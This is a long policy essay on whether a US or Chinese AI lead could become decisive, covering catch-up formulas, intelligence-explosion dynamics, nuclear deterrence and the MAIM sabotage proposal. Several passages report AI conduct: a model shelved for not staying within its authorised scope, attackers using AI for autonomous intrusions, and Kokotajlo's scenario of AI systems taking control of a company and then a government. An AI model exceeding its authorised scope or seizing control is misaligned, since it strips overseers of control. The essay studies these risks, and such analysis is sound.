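Estimates of *g* vary widely. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Anson Ho and colleagues, 2024) found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes *g* nearly 3. The paper's uncertainty range of five to 14 months corresponds to a *g* between 1.8 and 5.3. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated *g* at about 6. The same month, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI, argued for 16 to 60.

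| Growth in efficiency per year (*g*) | Estimate from | Catch-up time with 1/10 of the compute | Catch-up time with 1/100 of the compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | Epoch AI | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | MIRI researcher, low | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 | MIRI researcher, high | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

A hundredfold disadvantage takes only twice as long to overcome as a tenfold one, so a much larger budget gives a leader relatively little extra time. The choice of *g* determines whether a tenfold advantage lasts two years or seven months.

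The estimates differ mainly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues studied how well models predicted text between 2012 and 2023. Epoch AI's later estimate uses benchmark scores, which also rise when developers improve the training that follows text prediction. The MIRI researcher focused on how little computation later models needed to match an earlier model's score. Some of those later models learned from the outputs of larger ones, so his figure probably counts a good deal of this distillation as efficiency. A model that reasons for longer before answering can also score higher without more training. Similarly, the three American agencies call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of producing the data DeepSeek copied.

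One of the lower values of *g* is therefore likely to be more realistic for a follower that could no longer copy its rivals. The formula also assumes that the follower learns of every improvement as soon as the leader does, which secrecy would prevent. It treats computation and better methods as interchangeable, although some methods may work only at a scale the follower can't reach. It also holds the follower's compute constant. If that compute grows *h*-fold a year, ln *g* becomes ln(*gh*), so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and a *g* of 3 would need about one year instead of two if its compute tripled every year.

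By the end of that year the leader will have advanced further, so if both sides' budgets grow at the same rate, the follower stays about a year behind. A constant lag can be compared with the average American lead over China, which is seven months. With *g* and *h* both at 3, the formula implies that a leader seven months ahead has about 3.6 times as much compute as the follower. A tenfold difference in compute would fit the same lag only if *g* times *h* were about 50. The lag alone isn't enough to determine whether Chinese developers have more compute than outsiders think, adopt better methods quickly or copy a great deal.

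### Shorter leads, more hands

Diffusion makes it harder for any developer or state to gain a decisive strategic advantage, which should reduce a rival's reason to attack before that happens. It also increases the number of actors who can do serious harm. The size of the increase depends on how the capabilities spread. An engineer who changes jobs may add one competent developer to the frontier, while open weights can reach millions of users.

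Computer intrusion is an early example. In November 2025 Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that had used AI to carry out attacks largely autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic reports, this method had spread to every class of attacker it investigated. A politically motivated hacker with stolen access credentials, several financially motivated criminals and a state spy had each sustained campaigns against multiple victims, work that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. These attackers used Claude, so Anthropic could close their accounts, which it could not have done if they had run a comparable open-weight model on their own machines.

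James Fearon, in his chapter of the work by Kreps and colleagues, thinks wider access to mass-casualty weapons is a greater danger than one state's lead in AI. He argues that such a lead would be worth little against a nuclear-armed opponent. North Korea's economy is tiny compared with those of the United States and China, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon doubts that AI would change this, so he sees little sense in racing or attacking to stop a rival from taking the lead.

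Individuals and small groups may be harder to deter than states. If AI enabled anyone to design, build and release a deadly infectious disease, Fearon argues, more than one of the world's eight billion people would try. States have reasons to hold back, including the prospect of retaliation, any arms control agreements they have joined, and the difficulty of keeping the disease from their own populations. A lone attacker may not care about any of this, and threats cannot deter a laboratory from releasing a pathogen by mistake.

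Much of this argument depends on whether a lack of information is what stops people who want to use chemical or biological weapons. Fearon acknowledges that producing an agent in quantity and delivering it is also hard, and easier for the authorities to detect than knowing how to make it. A pathogen that spreads by itself would remove much of that difficulty, but he cites a review that found experts divided on whether anyone could design an effective one. AI might also speed up work on vaccines. Fearon offers his whole ranking of dangers as a guess. He also says he has no considered view on AI systems that might themselves threaten security, so his argument doesn't settle whether a lead would be dangerous for that reason.

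If Fearon is right, the United States and China share an interest in keeping the most dangerous biological and chemical capabilities from becoming widely available, just as the United States and the Soviet Union came to share an interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. He expects the spread of AI capabilities to be far harder to limit. Wide access probably has enormous scientific benefits, and inspectors would struggle to distinguish prohibited research from ordinary research.

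## What could make a lead grow until it is decisive

Diffusion has kept leads short so far. A leader could still pull far ahead if AI systems took over much of its research, if it used its income to buy far more computing power than rivals could afford, or if it stopped selling its best models. Even a large lead in AI would give a decisive strategic advantage only if the leader could turn it into power over states with nuclear weapons.

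### AI systems that speed up AI research

Developers increasingly use AI to write code and run experiments for the next generation of models. If better models make this research faster, each advance brings the next one sooner. The mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme version of this feedback in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion. Chan, Winter and colleagues' *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) has co-authors at rival developers, including OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The philosopher Toby Ord warns in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such feedback would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

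Feedback doesn't guarantee acceleration, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out how strong the feedback would have to be. They call an acceleration self-sustaining if it continues without any growth in the number of researchers or the supply of computing power. In their model this happens when

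*a* × *b* × *c* > 1.

Here *a* is the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1 per cent, *b* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI systems become 1 per cent more capable, and *c* is the percentage by which capability rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the three were 1.5, 1 and 0.5, their product would be 0.75. Each improvement would then lead to a smaller one, and growth would slow unless the developer kept adding people or chips.

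The condition for self-sustaining acceleration holds if one more point on the Epoch capability index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared. They base this on reports of how much AI helps engineers and call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They think the gain has been rising, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

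Anthropic's own measurements are similar. The share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from less than 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August, according to its R&D Automation Index. Yet the company found no sustained twofold acceleration. The 26 per cent is a rough figure because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

Bottlenecks may explain how AI could do much more of the work without a matching gain in speed. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its 2024 research computing for final training runs and the rest for experiments. An AI system that proposes ten times as many experiments is of limited use to a developer with only enough chips to run the same number as before. Progress may also come in spurts. Suppose two processes each account for half the computing used in training,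 and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the computing for that process to zero, overall efficiency would only double.

An acceleration could also be narrow. AI systems might improve quickly at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, while improving little at the work that drives the wider economy. A developer could then be far ahead in AI research without adding much to its country's economic or military strength.

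### How a constant lag can become a widening gap

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a leader might come to dominate even if its lead, measured in months, did not grow. He was responding to people who expected AI progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, only ten to a hundred times faster, and who thought no single project could become dominant when progress was spread across so many.

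Kokotajlo argues from military history. The best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860, and he thinks the Germany of 1939 could probably have defeated the whole world of 1910. By this reasoning, a 30-year technological lead would have been enough for world domination in the industrial era, though no country ever had one. If progress is ten to a hundred times faster, the equivalent lead is between three years and about four months, which is not unusual for a technology project. He didn't expect leaks and espionage to speed up as much, because they depend on people and institutions that change slowly. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build its own bomb. He put the chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage with progress this fast at 30 per cent or more.

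He overstates the case in one illustration. He compares a six-month lead to a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but with progress 10 to 100 times faster, six months is equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead would reach his 30-year benchmark only if progress were at least 60 times faster.

The general point is easy to show with a growth curve. Suppose that capability on some scale is 1/(*T* − *t*), where *t* is the present date and *T* is the date at which the curve would reach infinity. Capability then doubles every time the remaining time halves. If a follower is on the same curve but *L* years behind, the leader's capability divided by the follower's is

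1 + *L* / (*T* − *t*).

The table shows the result for a follower four months behind. The last column shows the same lag under steady exponential growth, with the same starting ratio and a doubling every 18 months.

| Time left before *T* | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Ratio | Ratio under exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.50 | 0.43 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| 1 year | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.33 | 1.17 |
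| 6 months | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.67 | 1.17 |
| 0.1 year (about five weeks) | 10.00 | 2.31 | 4.3 | 1.17 |

The follower in this example never slows down, and it always reaches the leader's current level four months later. The wider gap therefore helps the leader only if, in those four months, the leader can do something that the follower cannot later undo, such as disabling the follower's project.

Progress since 2024 looks more like the exponential case, because the Epoch index has risen steadily and a constant lag has meant a roughly constant gap in points. A straight line on such an index can be an exponential on another scale. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. Because chess ratings are logarithmic, the programs' odds of beating a player of fixed strength have risen exponentially. If capability followed 1/(*T* − *t*), the gap would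 widen on both scales with the same lag.

Ord doubts that AI capability could follow a growth curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Such curves come from a standard model in which capability *A* grows at a rate proportional to *A*^*r*. When *r* is 1, growth is exponential, and when *r* is 2, capability follows 1/(*T* − *t*), which becomes infinite at time *T*. The model treats improvement as continuous, but a developer has to build each new system before it can help with the next. Ord calls the length of one such round the generation time. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum, only a limited number of rounds fit before any given date, so capability can't become infinite by then, however much each round adds.

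The generation time would have to shrink quickly towards zero. If the first round took a year and each later round took half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit into two years. Rounds of one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on would shrink too slowly, because their total length would grow without limit. Ord thinks it very unlikely that developers could shorten the rounds indefinitely. He finds it more plausible that growth would speed up as AI takes over the research, settle into a faster exponential once the rounds can't get any shorter, and eventually level off.

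A follower could still fall a long way behind on this path. If the doubling time fell from 12 months to one, a constant four-month lag would raise the ratio between leader and follower from 1.26 to 16. The ratio would stay at 16 until the leader's growth levelled off. The follower would then catch up if it faced the same ceiling. Even a plain tenfold speed-up would make a four-month lag worth 40 months of progress at the old pace. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a tenfold speed-up in technology generally, or a century's progress in a decade, is likely if developers keep scaling AI without agreeing to slow down.

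Rival governments would struggle to tell which path they were on. Ord shows that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. For example, growth of 10, 20 and 30 per cent in successive months would look alarming but is compatible with a curve that never reaches infinity.

### Whether the lag would stay constant

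All these examples hold the follower's lag at four months. Kokotajlo later concluded in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) that he had been wrong to assume a lead would last in this way, because he had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a leader has 100 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 ideas a year, the lead is one year. If everyone becomes ten times as productive and the leader still has 100 such ideas, its lead is about five weeks. It would need 1,000 of them to stay a year ahead.

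He compares the developers to two identical cars that enter a motorway three seconds apart. As they accelerate, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. This is what happens if every developer keeps its discoveries to itself. If nine tenths of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is like a strong wind pushing both cars equally. The distance then grows only slightly, and the gap in time becomes much smaller.

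A lasting lead in time therefore depends on how much of the progress a single developer produces and keeps. Kokotajlo guesses that 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research might be enough if one company had that share at the start of an acceleration lasting several years. He also accepts that a decisive advantage may depend more on the lead in ideas than on the lead in time. If so, his correction weakens the original argument less, because the lead in ideas can still grow while the lead in time shrinks.

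Computing power is harder to copy than an idea, so concentrating it in one developer's hands could keep the lag from shrinking. This concentration would matter even more if AI did all the research. Research labour would then equal the number of chips multiplied by the efficiency of the AI running on them, an assumption Ord takes from recent economic models. A leader with ten times as many chips would have ten times as many AI researchers, and a rival that stole every idea would still have only a tenth of the labour to develop them further. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, so the leader's progress would be less than ten times as fast. In the standard model, progress is proportional to labour raised to a power of at most 1. If the power were one half, ten times the labour would make progress about 3.2 times as fast.

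A company can extend its lead by selling better models and spending the revenue on chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that this is already happening at individual companies, though they expect the larger economic feedback loops to be slower than the research loop. They also cite an estimate that better training methods have raised efficiency 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so the largest spenders may gain the most from better methods.

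Close competition makes it harder for a lead to grow because it limits what the leader can charge, as Anthropic's price cut in November suggests. A state could concentrate computing power without waiting for the market. In Kokotajlo's scenario, governments nationalise some of the leading companies and give them practically unlimited funding.

### Models that developers keep in-house

Kokotajlo also expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in an acceleration, using public research while keeping their own discoveries secret. A developer that doesn't sell its best model prevents rivals from distilling it and can still use it for research. But it loses the revenue, which his later review lists as a reason a secretive leader might fall behind rivals that sell. Investors can cover the loss for a while. When Kokotajlo wrote in 2019, Google's parent company was supporting DeepMind through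 losses he put at around a billion dollars a year.

Developers already hold back or restrict some of their strongest models, so public rankings can miss the real leader. Claude Mythos Preview, for instance, is missing from Epoch AI's table, although it beat GPT-5.5 in CAISI's Chrome test. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's reason was safety, but the decision left outsiders as uninformed as if the company had been hiding a lead. Until GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, OpenAI had a newer model than any of its models in the public rankings.

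At 15 points a year, a model that a developer finished three months before release would be nearly 4 points ahead of that developer's public products. That is more than half of OpenAI's lead over Google in June, so if companies differ by a few months in how long they wait to release models, the difference could hide much of a lead or make a company look ahead when it isn't. Neither Mythos Preview nor GPT-6.1 Astra proves that its developer was ahead overall, since rivals may also have had unreleased models.

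### Whether a large lead would be decisive in war

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a lead in AI could become decisive. They expect a country's economic power to depend on its AI chips, because enough capable AI agents running on them could rival a skilled workforce. They also expect superintelligence to speed up the invention of every other weapon, and suggest that a state that alone possessed it might overwhelm its rivals as the Conquistadors did the Aztecs. They propose that states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage.

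Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its opponents in most conflicts but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. It might do this with better drones or a cyberweapon that suddenly destroyed a country's critical infrastructure. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would no longer have to fear nuclear retaliation, because it could disarm its opponents first or stop their missiles.

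In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon argues that even a far superior AI is very unlikely to provide such a monopoly over a well-prepared nuclear state. A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried weapons almost simultaneously. The strike would take thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse under real conditions, so the attacker could not reliably estimate its chance of success. If there were 100 targets and an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying them all would be only 37 per cent, and a single surviving weapon could destroy a city.

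The defender could make the task harder still. Fearon relays a suggestion that if AI made submarines easy to find at sea, the United States, Russia and China could move their missile submarines into large inland lakes, where anti-submarine forces couldn't reach them. An attacker might try to disable the opponent's communications with a cyberattack, but the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would then need to strike physically or overthrow the government. States already keep nuclear systems largely disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them further.

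Fearon considers perfect missile defence even less likely. Hypersonic missiles can change course unpredictably, and a state could add more of them or use decoys to overwhelm the defence. It could also avoid missiles by smuggling small nuclear devices into the other country. Ukraine has already smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. Fearon thinks Russia's worries about American missile defence helped motivate Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo that such a defence cannot stop.

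If he is right, the weaker side in a conflict between an AI leader and another nuclear state could keep raising the risk of nuclear war. The outcome would then depend on how much each side cared about the dispute at least as much as on their relative strength. Overwhelming superiority in AI might not help a state win a dispute that mattered more to its opponent.

Fearon disagrees less with Hendrycks and colleagues about subnuclear dominance. He accepts that better targeting could help a state seize some territory, as in a Chinese attack on Taiwan. He also accepts that a state could greatly strengthen its conventional operations, at least in the short run, if it alone could disable an opponent's military networks and find every intrusion into its own. He doesn't know whether this is realistic. Any state without secure nuclear forces, including most countries that now host neither frontier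 developers nor nuclear weapons, would have much more to fear from an AI leader.

The speed of the acceleration affects both arguments. In the earlier example, the four-month lag becomes a ratio of 4.3 only in the last five weeks. A threatened state would have little time to hide its submarines or build new missiles, but the leader would also have little time to build factories for new weapons and train its armed forces to use them. Cyberweapons require little of this preparation, so they are probably the quickest way to turn a brief lead in AI into a military advantage. Rendall and colleagues also warn that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its systems.

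Nuclear weapons offer no protection against a takeover from within. In his review, Kokotajlo imagines a company gaining control of the American government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some illegal means, rather than by fighting the United States. In this scenario, AI systems that the company built or bought have usually already taken control of the company itself. Fearon's argument does not cover this case. He isn't sure what could be done about an AI able to brainwash or extort a country's leaders, though he suspects that nuclear weapons would then be among the lesser problems.

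## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive strategic advantage may try to stop the rival's AI project before it succeeds. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks and colleagues, March 2025) proposes a system of deterrence based on this incentive, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Each state would make clear that it would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, in the hope that nobody makes one. States would threaten each other, although companies own most of the projects at risk.

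### The proposal

If American developers began a project that could lead to superintelligence, they might lose control of the system, which would endanger China along with everyone else. If they kept control, the United States would be able to dominate China. Hendrycks and colleagues conclude that the Chinese government would have reason to disable the project in either case, and that the American government would reason the same way about a Chinese project.

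The project of most concern in "Superintelligence Strategy" is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research and development entirely on their own. A state that began one with a lead of a few months might reach superintelligence before its rival could respond.

The threatened response escalates in steps. A state would start by spying on the project and then sabotage it covertly, so that a training run produced a disappointing model. If that failed, it could turn to open cyberattacks and then to physical attacks on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. The most serious step is to threaten targets unrelated to AI.

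The proposal also includes several measures to stop either state from attacking by mistake or earlier than it needs to. Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke which response. They would put data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill few civilians, and avoid fortifying the centres heavily, since that could look like preparation for a bid for dominance. They would also let each other verify what large data centres were doing, to avoid attacks on ones that only run consumer services.

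In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney complained that it was unclear whether deterrence by sabotage was a forecast or a recommendation. In a later review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney treats it as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop their rivals. Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as both in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), a reply to critics published in a magazine that Hendrycks edits. They expect states to threaten sabotage whatever anyone recommends, and they argue that the stabilising measures would make the threats less dangerous. Even if they are right that states will be tempted to make these threats, the measures might not work.

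### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM echoes mutual assured destruction, the Cold War balance in which both sides had a second-strike capability. The two differ in what each side threatens and when it would act.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Act to be deterred | A nuclear attack | A bid for AI dominance |
| When the other side responds | After the attack | Before the project is complete |
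| Effect of the response | Punishes the attacker | Stops or delays the project |
| What each side leaves vulnerable | Its population | Its AI projects |

In the terms used for deterrence generally, MAIM is mostly denial, because the main threat is that the bid will fail.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven conditions that made nuclear deterrence work. An attack crosses a clear line, the victim can see it coming and knows who launched it, enough weapons survive to retaliate, the retaliation gets through, the weapons don't act on their own, and both sides understand the situation. Wildeford and Delaney think MAIM lacks the clear line, the visibility, the known attacker and the shared understanding, and they have doubts about the other three.

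Hendrycks and Khoja object that two of these conditions, surviving forces and attribution, apply only to retaliation. A state would sabotage a project because it saw a threat, so it wouldn't need weapons that had survived an attack. No one would need to identify the saboteur either, since the risk of anonymous sabotage could also discourage a project. This answers those two points but not the need for visibility, which matters even more for MAIM than for nuclear deterrence, because a nuclear power can wait until it has been attacked but a state relying on sabotage has to act on a prediction.

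Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of nuclear deterrence. The United States and the Soviet Union avoided war because neither could gain by striking first, whereas under MAIM striking first is the policy. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves offer American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme as a closer parallel. But Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China both have them.

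### Whether a rival could see a bid coming

Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), doubts that either state could follow the other's progress well enough. Chips, computing power and data centres are relatively easy to observe, but better algorithms or more efficient learning from data may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 surprised senior American officials in January 2025, even though the United States had been watching Chinese AI for years.

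Progress could also come faster than intelligence agencies can report and interpret it. They would have to watch at least a dozen American laboratories, or their Chinese counterparts, and many of these have several sites. Arnold thinks China has the easier job because American laboratories are poorly protected and an open society is easier to spy on. The United States learns something from the models that Chinese companies publish, but those companies are probably harder to infiltrate than American laboratories.

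A spy who can find out how close a rival is to superintelligence can often steal the work too, so the rival may not believe that the spying is meant only to keep the peace. A state that feared sabotage would also have good reason to hide its progress or spread false reports that it was behind.

Arnold distinguishes between missing a real bid for dominance and sabotaging a harmless project. American officials might, for example, see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence. The second mistake could be common even with good intelligence. Suppose ten of every 1,000 large AI projects are bids for dominance, and an intelligence service recognises nine of the ten but also misidentifies one in 20 of the harmless projects. It would raise the alarm about nine real bids and about 50 harmless projects, so only about 15 per cent of its alarms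 would be correct. A government that considered a missed bid fatal might still act on such an alarm.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but they blame the race to superintelligence rather than MAIM. They argue that states would watch each other anxiously with or without the proposal, and that MAIM at least includes ways to improve visibility. They point to early work on verifying chip locations and on using AI to help inspect data centres.

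Two states would still have to agree to such inspections. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing in Kreps and colleagues, think this unlikely because inspectors might need to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the systems. Inspectors of a general-purpose AI system could learn a good deal about a country's military and economy, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power plant learn little about the rest of a country's armed forces. If, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect, the threat of sabotage pushes states into accepting inspections, it would first have to work for some time without them.

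### Where to draw the line

Even a state with good intelligence would have to decide when to act. Wildeford and Delaney expect a problem that Schelling called salami tactics, in which a developer could approach superintelligence in steps each too small to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that using a large fleet of AI systems to design the next generation without human involvement would be a recognisable line.

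The line between fully autonomous research and research that humans supervise may be blurred in practice. Claude already leads part of Anthropic's AI research under human supervision. A developer could let AI lead almost all of its research, keep a few employees to approve decisions, and still claim that the research was not fully autonomous.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that a threshold as vague as "AGI" would be useless, but they don't think the line has to be exact, since people obey laws containing words like "reasonable". American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has brought down the American power grid. Governments could clarify their positions in regular talks, and an early, mild act of sabotage could serve as a warning.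 The legal comparison is weak, though, because courts decide what is reasonable in a disputed case, and no court could settle such a dispute between the United States and China.

In MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis considers what would have to change for deterrence by threat of sabotage to work. He starts from a 2023 article in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, called for an international ban on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Such a threat depends on a level of progress that other states can detect and interrupt early enough to prevent AI smarter than humans. A recursion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, may not qualify, because Abecassis thinks it could run its course in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond.

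According to Hendrycks and Khoja, most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months to years. If those projections prove wrong, they say, verification would let states enforce an earlier line. An earlier line would leave more time to respond, but it would prohibit more of the research that companies now do openly and profitably. Demanding that a rival stop such work would be compellence rather than deterrence, which is harder.

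Wildeford and Delaney point out that governments currently regard training an AI model as normal and bombing a data centre as outrageous. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as officials grasp the danger, and note that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also reject RAND researchers' charge that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They think this describes the state seeking dominance, and that the state threatening sabotage is defending itself.

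### Whether sabotage would work, and for how long

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would achieve much, because the victim could rebuild a data centre or move the training elsewhere. Future developers might also spread their training across many sites or put it underground. Mazarr recalls that he and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, objected in 2025 that neither the United States nor China can hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons.

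Hendrycks and Khoja consider today's AI projects highly exposed to sabotage. The largest data centres cost billions of dollars and give off too much heat to be easily built underground, most laboratories have poor security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. The two sides are partly discussing different tasks, since disrupting one project is far easier than crippling a country's whole AI industry. But disrupting one project may not be enough. OpenAI and Anthropic were almost level in June 2026, so a saboteur who stopped one would have left the other at the frontier.

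A temporary delay could also reverse the two countries' positions. Suppose American developers are seven months ahead, their average lead since 2023, and Chinese developers keep working at the same pace. An attack that delayed the Americans by four months would leave them three months ahead, but a 12-month delay would put China five months ahead and give the United States the motive for sabotage that China had before.

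A state might also take its chances with a project that it expected its rival to attack. Rehman and his colleagues argued that giving up a project costs about as much as losing it to sabotage, so there is little reason to give it up. Let *W* be the value of succeeding, *s* the chance that the project survives sabotage, and *K* whatever an unsuccessful bid costs beyond the project itself. Compared with stopping voluntarily, continuing pays if

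*s* × *W* > (1 − *s*) × *K*.

If *K* is zero, continuing is better than stopping whenever there is any chance of success. If success is worth 100 and the project has a one in ten chance of surviving, *K* must be more than about 11 for stopping to be better.

The reply by Hendrycks and Khoja in effect lists factors that would raise *K*. A state determined to continue would have to spend heavily on protecting the project, which would slow its research. It would also face increasingly severe interventions, and its refusal to negotiate would convince its rivals that it was hostile. They also think MAIM could be useful without stopping a project, since a threat aimed at the riskiest methods might persuade developers to use safer ones. This makes the proposal more plausible but also more modest, because slower and safer progress could still end in one state's dominance.

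### Escalation

Wildeford and Delaney think the threat of retaliation might deter sabotage. They cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, a statement of policy on the use of nuclear weapons, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders who sabotaged an American project could therefore risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja use the same kind of American threat to show that a red line can deter even when it is vague. If such a threat does deter attacks on the power grid, it may also deter attacks on data centres, which would make the threat of sabotage less credible.

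Mazarr and his colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with states watching each other for signs of a breakthrough and liable to misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja think an unstructured race would be worse, because a government might jump straight to a major attack, whereas an agreed escalation ladder would give it milder options and make its intentions clearer. The ladder would help only if the victim recognised the early steps as limited. Covert sabotage is a poor way to signal restraint, because the victim might not notice it or might mistake it for the start of a larger attack.

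Outside the debate over MAIM, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examine what might make a state willing to go to war to secure AI's advantages or deny them to a rival, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, summarizes their conclusion as war becoming more likely if people believe in powerful AI. He sees a trap for policy advisers, because telling leaders how much AI could change the world may make them more willing to attack.

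Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis suggest that governments may not recognise the danger and so may never threaten sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies and cyber forces routinely spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology, so they need little persuading. But ordering an operation against a nuclear power is much harder than preparing one, because a national leader would have to approve it and would need much more confidence in forecasts of the danger.

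### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller considers the options of a state that might be attacked. He groups them into protecting its AI projects, threatening the attacker and reassuring the attacker.

Protection is a form of denial that includes hardening sites, maintaining spare capacity, intercepting attacks and concealing targets. The American AI industry's size and variety already make it hard to cripple, but private companies may refuse to sacrifice efficiency for resilience. Mueller also counts action against a rival's means of attack as protection, though between the United States and China such action could start the war it was meant to prevent.

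A threat of retaliation can cost less than protection, because both countries already maintain powerful armed forces. The retaliation has to go beyond damaging the attacker's own AI projects, since a state losing the race might gladly sacrifice them to halt the leader's. Mueller compares this sacrifice to trading a rook for a queen. Existing forces probably do much to deter a large attack on either country's AI industry. A small covert attack is harder to deter, though an attack small enough to hide may achieve less.

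A state can make retaliation more credible by placing likely targets near civilians, so that an attacker expects a stronger response. Hendrycks and colleagues instead recommend building data centres in remote places, because they want limited sabotage to remain possible without a wider war. Each measure makes sense for its purpose, but a state can't do both with the same data centre.

As ways to reassure rivals, Mueller mentions shared research, transparency and even deliberately leaving AI projects vulnerable to sabotage, as MAIM requires. He notes that the last would be difficult for the United States, where many private companies own the infrastructure and much of it has backups. He also advises the leader not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces. The American government has limited influence over such claims, because companies and investors benefit from making them.

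These approaches can conflict, since a state can't protect its projects as well as possible and also leave them exposed to reassure a rival. Mueller still thinks most resilience measures would alarm a rival less than new weapons would, because such measures add little offensive power. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it. Mazarr's alternative to MAIM also centres on resilience, together with mutual promises not to attack AI projects, better intelligence and enough investment to avoid falling behind.

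The disagreement resembles the old one over missile defence. Backups and hardened buildings threaten nobody directly, but they could let a state complete a bid for dominance that its rival would otherwise have stopped. These defences look harmless if superintelligence arrives gradually and unevenly, as Mazarr expects, and dangerous if it arrives suddenly, as Hendrycks and Khoja fear. MAIM would also require an awkward level of security from developers, enough to keep out criminals but not enough to prevent a rival state from interfering.

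### Why fast catch-up weakens the motive

Mueller points out that China might not want to stop American progress. It could follow quickly, letting American companies pay for the early research and expecting to put the results to better use. Sabotage would then be counterproductive and espionage more valuable. Mazarr reports that, by most accounts, Chinese experts see the competition as gradual and think that spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model.

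The time lag affects what sabotage would be worth. Suppose a leader is about to gain a capability that its rival will match *L* months later, and each month in which only the leader has it costs the rival *v*. An attack that delays the leader by *d* months shortens that period by *d* or *L*, whichever is smaller. If the attack succeeds with probability *p*, the expected gain is

*p* × *v* × min(*d*, *L*).

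Let *p* be one half, *v* be 10 and *d* be 12 months. A rival four months behind gains 20 from the attack, and one that is two years behind gains 60. If the expected losses from attacking, including those from retaliation, are 40, only the rival that is two years behind has reason to strike.

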